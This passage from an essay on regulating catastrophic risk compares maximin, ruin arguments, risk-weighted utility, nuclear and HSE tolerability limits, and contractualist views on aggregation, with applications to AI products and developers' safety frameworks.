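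Guarding against the worst case no longer fits when the product also speeds up medicine or makes other things safer. Suppose a disease kills two million people a year, and the standard product might help researchers find a cure. Nobody can say how likely the cure or the disaster is. The table shows the possible deaths in a year.

| | Cure, no disaster | Cure and disaster | Neither | Disaster, no cure |
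|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million |
| Withhold | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |

Maximin still favors withholding, because three million deaths are worse than two million. But Gardiner's principle no longer permits using maximin, because people care enormously about the possible cure and two million deaths are hardly an acceptable minimum.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, favors release. It compares each option's result with the best possible result in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Releasing the product could lead to at most one million more deaths than withholding it, while withholding it could lead to two million more than releasing it. Some economists prefer this rule as a form of precaution because it gives weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin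 because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

Sunstein applies the point about lost benefits to AI, writing that eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A company that wants to release a chatbot can therefore argue that Gardiner's principle doesn't apply, because people would lose future cures without it. But this argument works only if the cures depend on that release. If researchers could use the model under controlled access, people would lose only a convenience if the company withheld the consumer version.

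### Is maximin ever rational?

Many economists think maximin makes sense only for someone with an unlimited fear of risk. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people know the probabilities. It would be absurdly timid to refuse a risk known to be 1 in a trillion, but that may not be true when the probability is unknown.

Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that such cases exist, because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but those probabilities would not be a good basis for policy. He doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. But he thinks complete ignorance of the odds is rare, since regulators can usually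 give at least a range.

His most practical objection is that maximin can seem affordable for one product but be ruinous as a general policy. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with some lesser disasters that are 90 percent likely. If it spent whatever it took to eliminate each catastrophe, it might have no money left for the likely disasters.

Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. In the standard example, the possible loss is 2,000 times the yearly benefit, which is a good reason for caution if nobody knows the odds. When a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be unwise, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

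### Repeated risks of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule for a narrower set of dangers. They compare society to a gambler who can lose everything and never return to the table. If the chance of ruin in any one year is p, the chance of ruin at some point in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

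A 1 in 10,000 annual risk of ruin adds up to about 1 percent over a century, 10 percent over a thousand years and 63 percent over 10,000 years, and it keeps climbing toward certainty. Each year's risk looks acceptable on its own, and the argument for accepting it is just as good the next year. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as inevitable. They add that the harm of ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

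Ruin here means something like human extinction or the end of life on Earth. A million deaths would be horrific, but humanity would recover. The product in the standard example therefore calls for ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis, unless the catastrophe could spread around the world. The ruin argument applies to the more extreme version, in which the product might kill everyone.

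Even there, near-certain ruin depends on the risk continuing indefinitely at the same level. If the yearly chance started at 1 in 10,000 and halved every year as engineers improved the product, the total chance over all time would be only about 1 in 5,000. If the yearly chance stayed at 1 in 10,000 but people abandoned the product after twenty years, the total would be about 1 in 500. Both are alarming chances of extinction, but extinction would be far from inevitable. The argument is more convincing against many such products at once, since a hundred of them, kept for a century, would together carry a 63 percent chance of ruin.

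The claim of infinite harm is weaker. Humanity would probably not have lasted forever, so the loss from extinction is enormous but finite. Treating the harm as infinite also gives no guidance when both options carry some risk of ruin. Suppose pandemics pose a 3 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction, and a new technology would cut that to 1 in 10,000 while adding a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of its own. Multiplying by infinity makes both options infinitely bad, but using the technology is the sensible choice because it lowers the total risk from 3 to 2 in 10,000.

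Taleb and colleagues distrust this kind of reasoning. They say that warning people may starve without genetically modified crops is no better than urging the poor to play Russian roulette for money. They argue that hunger comes mainly from bad policy and has simpler remedies. They also argue that new interventions tend to create new dangers, so it is usually wiser to stop whatever is causing a threat. This is good advice when there is a simpler remedy or a human activity to stop, but it offers little help against a natural threat such as an asteroid.

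The conclusions Taleb and colleagues reach depend heavily on which risks they think can spread. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power because an accident stays local, but they want severe limits on modified crops because the plants can breed with wild relatives and farmers grow the same few varieties over vast areas. The Parrott Lab, at the University of Georgia, objects that this argument leaves out biological constraints. Taleb and colleagues answer such critics by saying that nobody asks an expert on roulette odds whether he is a carpenter. But whether a fault in one crop could destroy the world's food supply is a biological question, and the formula for ruin is no use until someone has answered it.

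### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

People can be cautious because they don't know the odds, or because they think bad outcomes deserve extra attention even when the odds are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates these two motives and argues that the second is the better basis for precaution. A regulator with that motive can be more careful than an expected-value calculation requires without letting the worst case decide everything.

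In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) illustrates this with a choice of career. A music student has a 10 percent chance of a success worth 10, and a law student has a 99 percent chance of a success worth 1. Failure is worth nothing. The expected values are 1 for music and 0.99 for law, so music is slightly better. Someone more cautious might replace each chance of success with its square. Music is then worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and law about 0.98, so law is much better.

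The general method, *risk-weighted expected utility*, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. In an expected value calculation the weight is the chance itself, but a cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the chance raised to a power k above 1, where a higher k means more caution.

In the standard example, the improvement is avoiding a $10 trillion loss, which happens with a probability of 0.9999 a year. If dollars measure how good or bad each outcome is, the weighted loss is

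$10 trillion × (1 − 0.9999ᵏ),

which is very close to k × $1 billion. The yearly benefit is $5 billion, so the decision changes at about k = 5.

| k | Weight on the worse half of outcomes | Weighted loss per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1 billion | Release |
| 2 | 75% | $2 billion | Release |
| 2.5 | 82% | $2.5 billion | Release |
| 5 | 97% | $5 billion | Break-even |
| 10 | 99.9% | $10 billion | Withhold |

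Buchak suggests, very tentatively, that the limit of reasonable caution is near caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. That corresponds to a k of about 2.6. A k of 5 means caring 31 times as much. She considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well.

By her standard, even a very cautious regulator would release the standard product, though with much less room for error, because the break-even probability falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 5,200. The health department's high value for a statistical life did not change the decision on its own, but it does now because it raises the weighted loss to about $5.6 billion.

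These results depend on using a power of the probability, which nobody has shown to be the right form. Two people could put the same total weight on the worse half of outcomes, but one of them might refuse the product because they care far more about the worst 1 in 10,000.

When k is a whole number, the method amounts to imagining the gamble played k times and valuing it at the expected worst result. A drug that kills about 100 of its users every year has the same expected death toll as the rare catastrophe. With k at 5, however, the drug counts as about 112 deaths a year, because even the worst of five years is close to normal, while the catastrophe counts as about 500.

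The difference disappears if the regulator looks at each person's prospects instead of the total, because a user of either product faces the same 1 in a million risk of death. Buchak mostly takes this individual view, reasoning about what each affected person would accept. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. For example, a driver with broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. She applies this principle to future generations, who cannot tell us what climate risks they would accept.

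Users who knew about a consumer product's danger when they chose it may have shown how much risk they will accept. People who don't use the product have made no such choice, and since they gain nothing from it, even those most willing to take risks would have no reason to agree.

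## Setting limits on tolerable risk

Under cost-benefit analysis, larger gains for users can always justify greater danger to people who gain nothing. If each user in the standard example gained $100 a year instead of $50, the break-even probability would double to 1 in 1,000, and a regulator could expose non-users to twice the risk. A *tolerability limit* is a level of risk above which a regulator refuses an activity regardless of its ordinary benefits, so non-users keep the same protection no matter how popular the product becomes.

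Limits also help against commercial pressure. Suppose the product is finished, the launch is a month away, and analysts put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,500, which is worse than the break-even figure of 1 in 2,000. The company could justify the launch by arguing that each user really gains $67 instead of $50, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. If a regulator had set a limit of 1 in 2,000 before anyone built the product, that argument would make no difference. The company could still lower its estimate of the danger to meet the limit.

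A company that never states how much risk it will accept still accepts some amount through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily tell how much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a stated tolerance also lets people see when a company later weakens its standards.

### From reactors to a general scheme

*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mentions an early proposal by F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. In 1967, Farmer suggested a limit for reactors under which accidents that released more radioactive iodine had to be rarer.

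Two years later the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out how much risk society already tolerates. He compared death rates with estimated benefits for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those others impose on them.

The United States set official goals only after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. In 1980, the advisory committee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed trial figures in pairs, each with an upper limit that no reactor should exceed and a lower goal to aim for. The NRC adopted two numerical goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of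 fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

Britain went further and built a scheme for workplace hazards in general. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, recommended that the government explain what risks it considered tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, responded in 1988 with a document on nuclear risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set out the wider scheme, which HSE still uses unchanged.

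### Three bands of risk

HSE sorts risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable, and HSE would rule out the activity unless the operator could make it safer or there were exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, and HSE usually asks for further precautions only if they are reasonably practicable.

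In the middle band, people may accept the risk in exchange for benefits such as jobs, convenience or electricity, but only if the operator has made the risk *as low as reasonably practicable*. In British law, this means adding a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the maker of the standard product should pay up to $500 million a year for a safeguard that halved the danger. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, the maker would have to pay up to $1.5 billion a year.

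Costs and benefits therefore matter mainly in the middle band. HSE combined fixed limits with cost-benefit analysis because it found fault with each on its own. Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper bound on risk, and HSE believes society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". But regulators who rely only on fixed limits may act on far-fetched worst cases, at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.

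HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and related trades died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, so the risk even in dangerous industries was far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. In most cases, the duty to keep reducing risk in the middle band does more to protect people than the limit above it.

The standard example can fall into different bands, depending on who the million victims might be.

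| Who shares the risk equally | Yearly risk to each person | HSE band |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion people | 1 in 80 million | Broadly acceptable |
| The 100 million users | 1 in a million | Border of broadly acceptable and tolerable |
| 10 million people in one large city | 1 in 100,000 | Tolerable if reduced as far as practicable |
| The entire population of a city of one million | 1 in 10,000 | Border of tolerable and unacceptable |

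An average over the whole world can hide a serious risk to a few people. HSE therefore calculates the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed position, such as someone living next to the plant. It also looks beyond averages when it enforces the law. In the late 1990s the average person in Britain had a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.5 million of dying from a gas fire, explosion or poisoning, which is broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a greater danger.

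Limits on individual risk don't help when a catastrophe could strike anyone. A million deaths spread over eight billion people leave each person with a small risk, so a regulator who wants to prevent them needs a separate limit on the risk of events that kill many people at once.

### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Engineers show this kind of danger with a *frequency-number curve*, or FN curve. They list the accidents a plant could have and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For every number N, they add up the yearly frequencies of all accidents that would kill N or more people. They plot the totals against N, with each step along either axis representing a factor of ten. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the plant's curve has to stay below it.

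The slope of the line determines how much rarer a larger accident must be. At a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so frequency multiplied by deaths is the same all along the line. At a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which gives extra weight to deaths that happen together.

HSE published one point for such a line. It considers a site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. Extending that point at a slope of −1 gives

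50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, and 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million.

An event that kills a million people could then happen no more than once in 100 million years on average. The standard example has a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 10,000 times the limit.

Other European countries are stricter. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009), European practice converged on a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents with one death, and the limit falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. The Netherlands long used the same limits for hazardous plants.

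| Deaths in one event | HSE's point extended at slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 | Standard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 |

The product passes the only test HSE published, since its chance of killing 50 or more people is half the permitted level. It fails when someone extends the test to an event with 20,000 times as many deaths. HSE allows extending the test to other death tolls, but warns that its figures apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam.

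HSE also wrote its criterion for a single site, such as one company's chemical works or one pipeline. If 10,000 sites were each exactly at the limit, together they would have two accidents a year that killed 50 people each, for an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, the same as in the standard example. The 10,000-fold excess disappears if a product with 100 million users is compared with a whole industry instead of one site, which seems fairer. Under the Dutch line, treating the product as 10,000 sites would still leave it ten million times over the limit, so the result there depends heavily on the line's slope.

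### What the numbers rest on

HSE based its group limit on Canvey Island, an area on the Thames where people lived close to oil and gas installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on one government's judgment about one place.

The American figure of 0.1 percent has a similar history. The NRC thought it low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern. Many in the industry had argued for 1 percent. Nobody derived either number from a theory of what people owe each other.

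Starr's method has the same difficulty, because people may bear a risk without having accepted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this in 1978 by asking a group of people in Oregon about thirty activities and technologies. The respondents judged the existing risks of most of these too high. A limit based on past behavior could therefore preserve risks that people already want reduced.

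A risk limit can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful. A town can't prove that 30 miles per hour is exactly the right speed limit, but its residents are better off with it than if each driver decided what was safe. Problems arise when people use a number outside the setting it came from. HSE calls its figures guidelines that need common sense, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how industry uses them in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

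### A thousand products under the limit

Suppose companies sell 1,000 products like the standard one, each with its own independent 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. Averaged over the world's population, every one of them has an individual risk far below HSE's lowest line. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent.

Together, the products would kill an average of 100,000 people a year, but a regulator who checked them one at a time would find no reason to refuse any of them.

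Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem. In 1983 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a trial objective that each reactor's chance of a large core melt should be less than 1 in 10,000 per year. If a hundred reactors each had exactly that risk, the chance of a melt somewhere in the country would be about 1 percent a year.

One solution is to set a limit on the total risk and divide it up. The NRC's advisory committee supported a similar rule within a single plant, under which no safety issue should use up more than about 10 percent of any numerical objective. A government could do the same for products. If it would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million-death event from all consumer products together, ten products like the standard one would reach that limit.

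But the government would then have to decide which ten to approve. If it approved the first ten to apply, it might have to turn away a cancer treatment because ten slightly better navigation apps applied earlier. To avoid that, it would have to compare what the products are worth. A shared limit can keep the total risk down, but choosing among the products requires much of the cost-benefit analysis that limits were supposed to replace.

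### Limits that cost lives

Rejecting one product often means using another, which may be more harmful. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisers estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. They proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output from a nuclear plant. A reactor expected to cause 15 deaths would exceed that limit. If the power company then built a coal plant that caused 100, the limit would have led to 85 more deaths.

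The NRC's final policy partly addresses this with a qualitative goal that the risks to society from nuclear power should be "comparable to or less than" those of viable competing ways to generate electricity. HSE allows otherwise intolerable risks for exceptional reasons, such as when emergency services have to take them for a short time to save lives.

Exceptions like these are sensible, but they expose the regulator to commercial pressure again, because companies tend to believe their own products are exceptional. The regulator could limit the effect of this pressure by counting only lives saved as a benefit and requiring evidence that no safer alternative would save them. The standard product saves no lives, so its maker would not get an exception.

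### Risks too small to measure

A limit is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when an operator has broken it. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, objects that the extra cancer risk allowed by the US goals is so small that it tends to be hidden by ordinary variation in cancer rates. Suppose 50,000 people live within ten miles of a reactor and about 100 of them die of cancer each year. The goal allows one additional death every ten years, but chance alone moves the yearly count up or down by about ten, so counting deaths could not show whether the plant was meeting the goal.

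Regulators therefore calculate such risks instead of measuring them. Engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then work out which combinations of failures would melt the reactor core. They can base many of these estimates on operating records, but the result still depends on whether they have thought of every important combination. The NRC's advisers warned in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but still thought that numerical goals would make regulators' decisions more consistent.

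The NRC has been reluctant to turn its goals into binding limits. In 2024 it removed numerical risk limits from its draft of Part 53, a new licensing rule for reactors, on the grounds that the goals were for general use and not for judging particular plants. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the final rule, issued in 2026, for still referring to the goals without defining a clear standard of acceptable safety. Applicants choose their own measures, and the institute expects most of them to use the established benchmarks anyway. This gives the public less protection and companies less certainty than a clear limit would.

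### Numerical limits for AI

AI companies have mostly avoided setting a numerical limit on the risk they will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

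Some other industries set very strict numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a US aviation standard that failures preventing a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A dangerous ability is only a rough proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what other obstacles they face.

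In 2024, Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which companies would first state how much risk is too much, for example by capping how far a model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. They would use those limits to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the thresholds for everyday decisions, because abilities are easier to test than risks. Nuclear regulators similarly use the chance of a core melt as a proxy for the risk of cancer deaths. But engineers can calculate the deaths a core melt would cause much better than anyone can yet calculate the harm from an AI model with a given test score.

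A rough comparison suggests that an industrial limit would be very demanding. By the median estimates of experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues, AI that could match a top team of virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. HSE's extended line allows a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10 million for an event that kills 100,000 people. The estimated increase is 120,000 times that limit.

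However, those experts were considering AI as a whole, while HSE's limit is for one site. Even if AI were allowed as much risk as 10,000 sites, the increase would be 12 times too large. The estimates are uncertain enough, though, that the true increase could be under the limit.

Some developers avoid the question of total risk by considering only *marginal risk*, the risk a product adds to what would exist without it. European transport regulators similarly require new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI companies use many different baselines, including their competitors' models, and that these baselines change. Suppose each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the one before, and the first has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing the catastrophe in the standard example. After twenty such increases, the chance could reach about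 1 in 1,500, although no single release added much. A fixed limit on total risk would stop this gradual increase, provided someone could estimate the total.

Someone also has to choose the limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to involve the public, for instance through panels of different groups with a stake in the decision. Researchers could also survey people about AI, as Fischhoff and colleagues did about older technologies. The answers might be hard to use, because most people have little feeling for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. It would probably help to show respondents how many deaths to expect at each level of risk and what they would give up to reach it.

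## Whether small gains add up, and whether deaths in one event count for more

The standard product passes a cost-benefit analysis because 100 million gains of $50 add up to $5 billion. But that total is spread across users who each get a slightly better year, while each victim of the catastrophe dies. Adding gains or losses across different people is called *aggregation*, and philosophers disagree about whether enough small gains can ever outweigh a death.

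### Comparing people one at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that small gains to many people cannot add up to outweigh a severe harm to one person. In his best-known example, Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Heavy equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can either free him now, which means cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, joked that few people outside the philosophy department at Harvard, where Scanlon taught, might share this conviction.

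Scanlon's reasoning comes from *contractualism*, the theory that an act is right if it follows a principle no individual could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony and a viewer can object to missing some football, but a million viewers cannot combine their objections into a stronger one. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the right policy is the one that keeps the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible. If the standard product kills someone, that person's complaint is losing their life, while a user who had to go without the product would have lost $50. By this comparison, the regulator should withhold the product even if it had eight billion users.

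Derek Parfit objected that repeatedly refusing to add up small benefits can leave everyone worse off. The blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) sets out his argument, which starts from a choice between giving one person another year of life and giving many other people another minute each. Suppose a community of a million and one people faces this choice once for each member. Always choosing the year gives everyone one more year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone a million minutes, or nearly two years. The argument works because the same people receive all the small gains, but someone who dies in the first catastrophe receives none of the later ones.

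Comparing people strictly one at a time also has the harsh implication that a rescuer should save one person from death rather than save a million others from paralysis.

### Counting only the larger claims

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposed a compromise called *partial aggregation*. A rescuer adds up smaller claims only if each is large enough compared with the largest claim on the other side. On this view, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches can.

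Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are large enough by asking whether a person could decently put their own claim ahead of a stranger's life. Someone about to lose the use of their legs may spend their money on preventing that instead of on saving the stranger, but someone with a headache may not spend it on curing the headache. The $50 gain seems to fail this test too, since anyone who could save a dying stranger by giving up $50 should do it.

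If so, the $5 billion total no longer matters, and the regulator has to ask how much the product matters to the people who need it most. The chatbot survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a minority of users value AI tools far more than the rest do. If some of these users rely on the tools to manage a serious illness, their claims might be strong enough to weigh against a death, even though most users' claims would not be.

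Many people share Voorhoeve's judgments. In an online survey of 532 people, 64 percent said that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 percent would save the one life in both cases, and only 4 percent would let enough of the smaller harms outweigh the death in both. Most respondents were philosophers or philosophy students, so the general public might answer differently. Voorhoeve also cites a 1990 plan in Oregon to ration public health insurance for poor people by cost-effectiveness. Officials ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

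Horton argues in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that partial aggregation gives absurd answers when a group contains people with different injuries. Hart gives an example in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. A hospital can help Ward A, where one patient is dying, or Ward B, where 1,000 patients will each lose a finger. Partial aggregation doesn't count lost fingers against a life, so the hospital should help Ward A. Then 100 patients facing paralysis arrive in Ward A, and five who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward B. Under some versions of partial aggregation, the hospital should now switch to Ward B, because five lost limbs outweigh one death and 1,000 lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paralysis. It should switch even though Ward A's new patients are more numerous and worse off than Ward B's.

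Hart agrees that any view that implied this should be rejected, but thinks careful versions can avoid it. Even those versions have a milder odd result. They imply that a hospital should save five limbs rather than one life, and 1,000 fingers rather than prevent 100 cases of paralysis, but that if it has to make both choices as one package, it should save the life and prevent the paralysis. Hart replies that a football team with the better player in every position can still lose the match because players affect each other, and that claims can affect each other too. That may be tolerable in a hospital, but if a product regulator's answer depended on whether it reviewed two products together or separately, companies would have a reason to bundle them.

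### Deaths for convenience

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that most of us already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, but hardly anyone thinks the government has a duty to impose it. Anyone who answers that the limit should be 50 has to explain why it should not be 40 or 30. Some states raised their limits in 1987, and Congress repealed the federal limit in 1995. Morris (2011) cites an estimate that this repeal led to 12,545 deaths in ten years.

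Norcross also argues by small steps. Enough mutilations are worse than one death, enough broken ankles are worse than those mutilations, and so on through sprained ankles down to headaches. Unless one of these steps fails, enough headaches are worse than a death.

He then looks for a moral difference between setting a high speed limit and killing one person to cure a vast number of headaches. He argues that it doesn't matter morally that nobody knows who the speed limit will kill. If a few people have survived a disaster in New York, a governor who has them identified and shot is no worse than one who kills them by dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city without learning who they are. He also rejects the explanation that the speed limit's victims chose the risk or gained from it, because some are children, and others die from exhaust fumes without ever going near a car.

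Norcross is right that some victims gain nothing. But most drivers gain from the higher speed limit, and they might accept it even if they thought only of themselves. A person killed to cure other people's headaches would have no such selfish reason to agree.

### Judging by prospects or by results

Judging a decision *ex ante* means looking at each person's prospects beforehand, while judging it *ex post* means looking at what finally happens to each person.

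If the million victims in the standard example could be anyone in the world, each person faces a yearly risk of 1 in 80 million, which costs them 12.5 cents. Each user gains $50, so every user is much better off ex ante. Ex post, if the event happens, about 12,500 users and 987,500 other people die so that each user can gain $50.

Rüger describes an example the philosopher Johann Frick uses to defend the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. A safe vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. A riskier vaccine would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the riskier vaccine, so someone who judges ex post and compares the worst-off individuals picks the safe one.

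Frick asks what we would choose for a single child. If a full life in good health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralyzed leg 8, the riskier vaccine is better for that child, and for every other child, because its expected value is 9.99. A government that chose it could tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that it had done what was best for their child. It could not say this about a vaccine that was sure to fail for 1,000 children whose names it already knew, and Frick would reject that vaccine.

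Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but thinks it makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain fires at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where the thicker glass will stop the bullets but the hostages will be left with lasting scars. If the bystander can see who is in the weak box, contractualism requires him to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. On Rüger's numbers, each hostage then has slightly better prospects if the villain fires at the weak box, about 9.62 out of 10 against 9.52. On the ex ante view, the bystander should therefore let the person in the weak box die, only because he can't see who she is.

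A company could exploit this by not running tests that would show which customers its product would kill. Frick partly prevents this, since he excuses ignorance only where finding out would be unreasonably burdensome. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes revising the view so that only objective risk weakens a complaint, and not knowing who is in danger does not. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harm people actually suffer and the risk they had to live with. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of a risk that was worth taking should get compensation.

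### People who gain nothing

Someone who does not use the product bears the 12.5 cents of risk and gets nothing for it. Frick's argument from the single child fails here because the product is not in that person's interest. A contractualist can still compare complaints, and the outcome depends on how many people share the danger. The table assumes that money is a fair measure of each complaint.

| Who shares the risk equally | Yearly cost of the risk to each person | Each user's loss if withheld | Stronger complaint ex ante |
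|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion people | 12.5 cents | About $50 | Users: release |
| 20 million non-users | $50 | $50 | Equal |
| 10 million non-users | $100 | $50 | Non-users: withhold |
| 1 million non-users | $1,000 | $50 | Non-users: withhold |

Cost-benefit analysis supports releasing the product in every row, because the totals never change. Contractualism better protects a small group here from bearing all the danger for other people's convenience.

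But the comparison also ignores the number of users. If the product had only one user, that person's $50 benefit would still be larger than the 12.5-cent cost of the risk to anyone else, so a contractualist would have to accept 100 expected deaths a year for one person's navigation app. When a risk is spread across the whole world, refusing to add up the small costs to each person leaves people with almost no protection from it.

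The ex post view also struggles with rare catastrophes. In the vaccine case some deaths are practically certain, but the standard catastrophe will probably not happen in anyone's lifetime. If a possible death were enough to block a product, hardly anything could be sold. If the complaint instead shrinks with the chance that anybody dies, the complaint against the rare catastrophe is 10,000 times weaker than the complaint against a drug that kills about 100 users every year, because the number of victims does not count. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a general dilemma in which contractualists who judge ex post struggle to justify most public policy, while those who judge ex ante struggle to say how they differ from cost-benefit analysts.

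### Small risks taken many times

Most people think it is fine to drive to a pharmacy for someone's headache pills, even though the trip puts other people at a tiny risk of death. They also think it is wrong to kill someone to cure any number of headaches. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) argues that these opinions conflict. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu retells his argument with a long corridor lined with buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives a stranger one ticket in an enormous lottery whose winner dies. Pressing any one button seems fine, but someone who presses them all cures a vast number of headaches and is certain to kill one person. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) finds the same conflict when each cure endangers only the person who takes it.

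Selling a product is much like walking down that corridor. If the danger in the standard example grows in proportion to the number of users, each user adds one-millionth of an expected death a year. Few people would stop a single sale over that risk, but 100 million sales add up to 100 expected deaths a year.

Wu shows that partial aggregation runs into the same difficulty even in cases without risk. Suppose saving 20 arms outweighs saving one life, and saving 20 fingers outweighs saving one arm, but saving any number of fingers never outweighs saving a life. A rescuer saves 40 arms instead of two lives on Monday, 1,600 fingers instead of 80 arms on Tuesday, and one life instead of 3,200 fingers on Wednesday. The rescuer would have saved twice as many lives, arms and fingers by choosing the other option each day.

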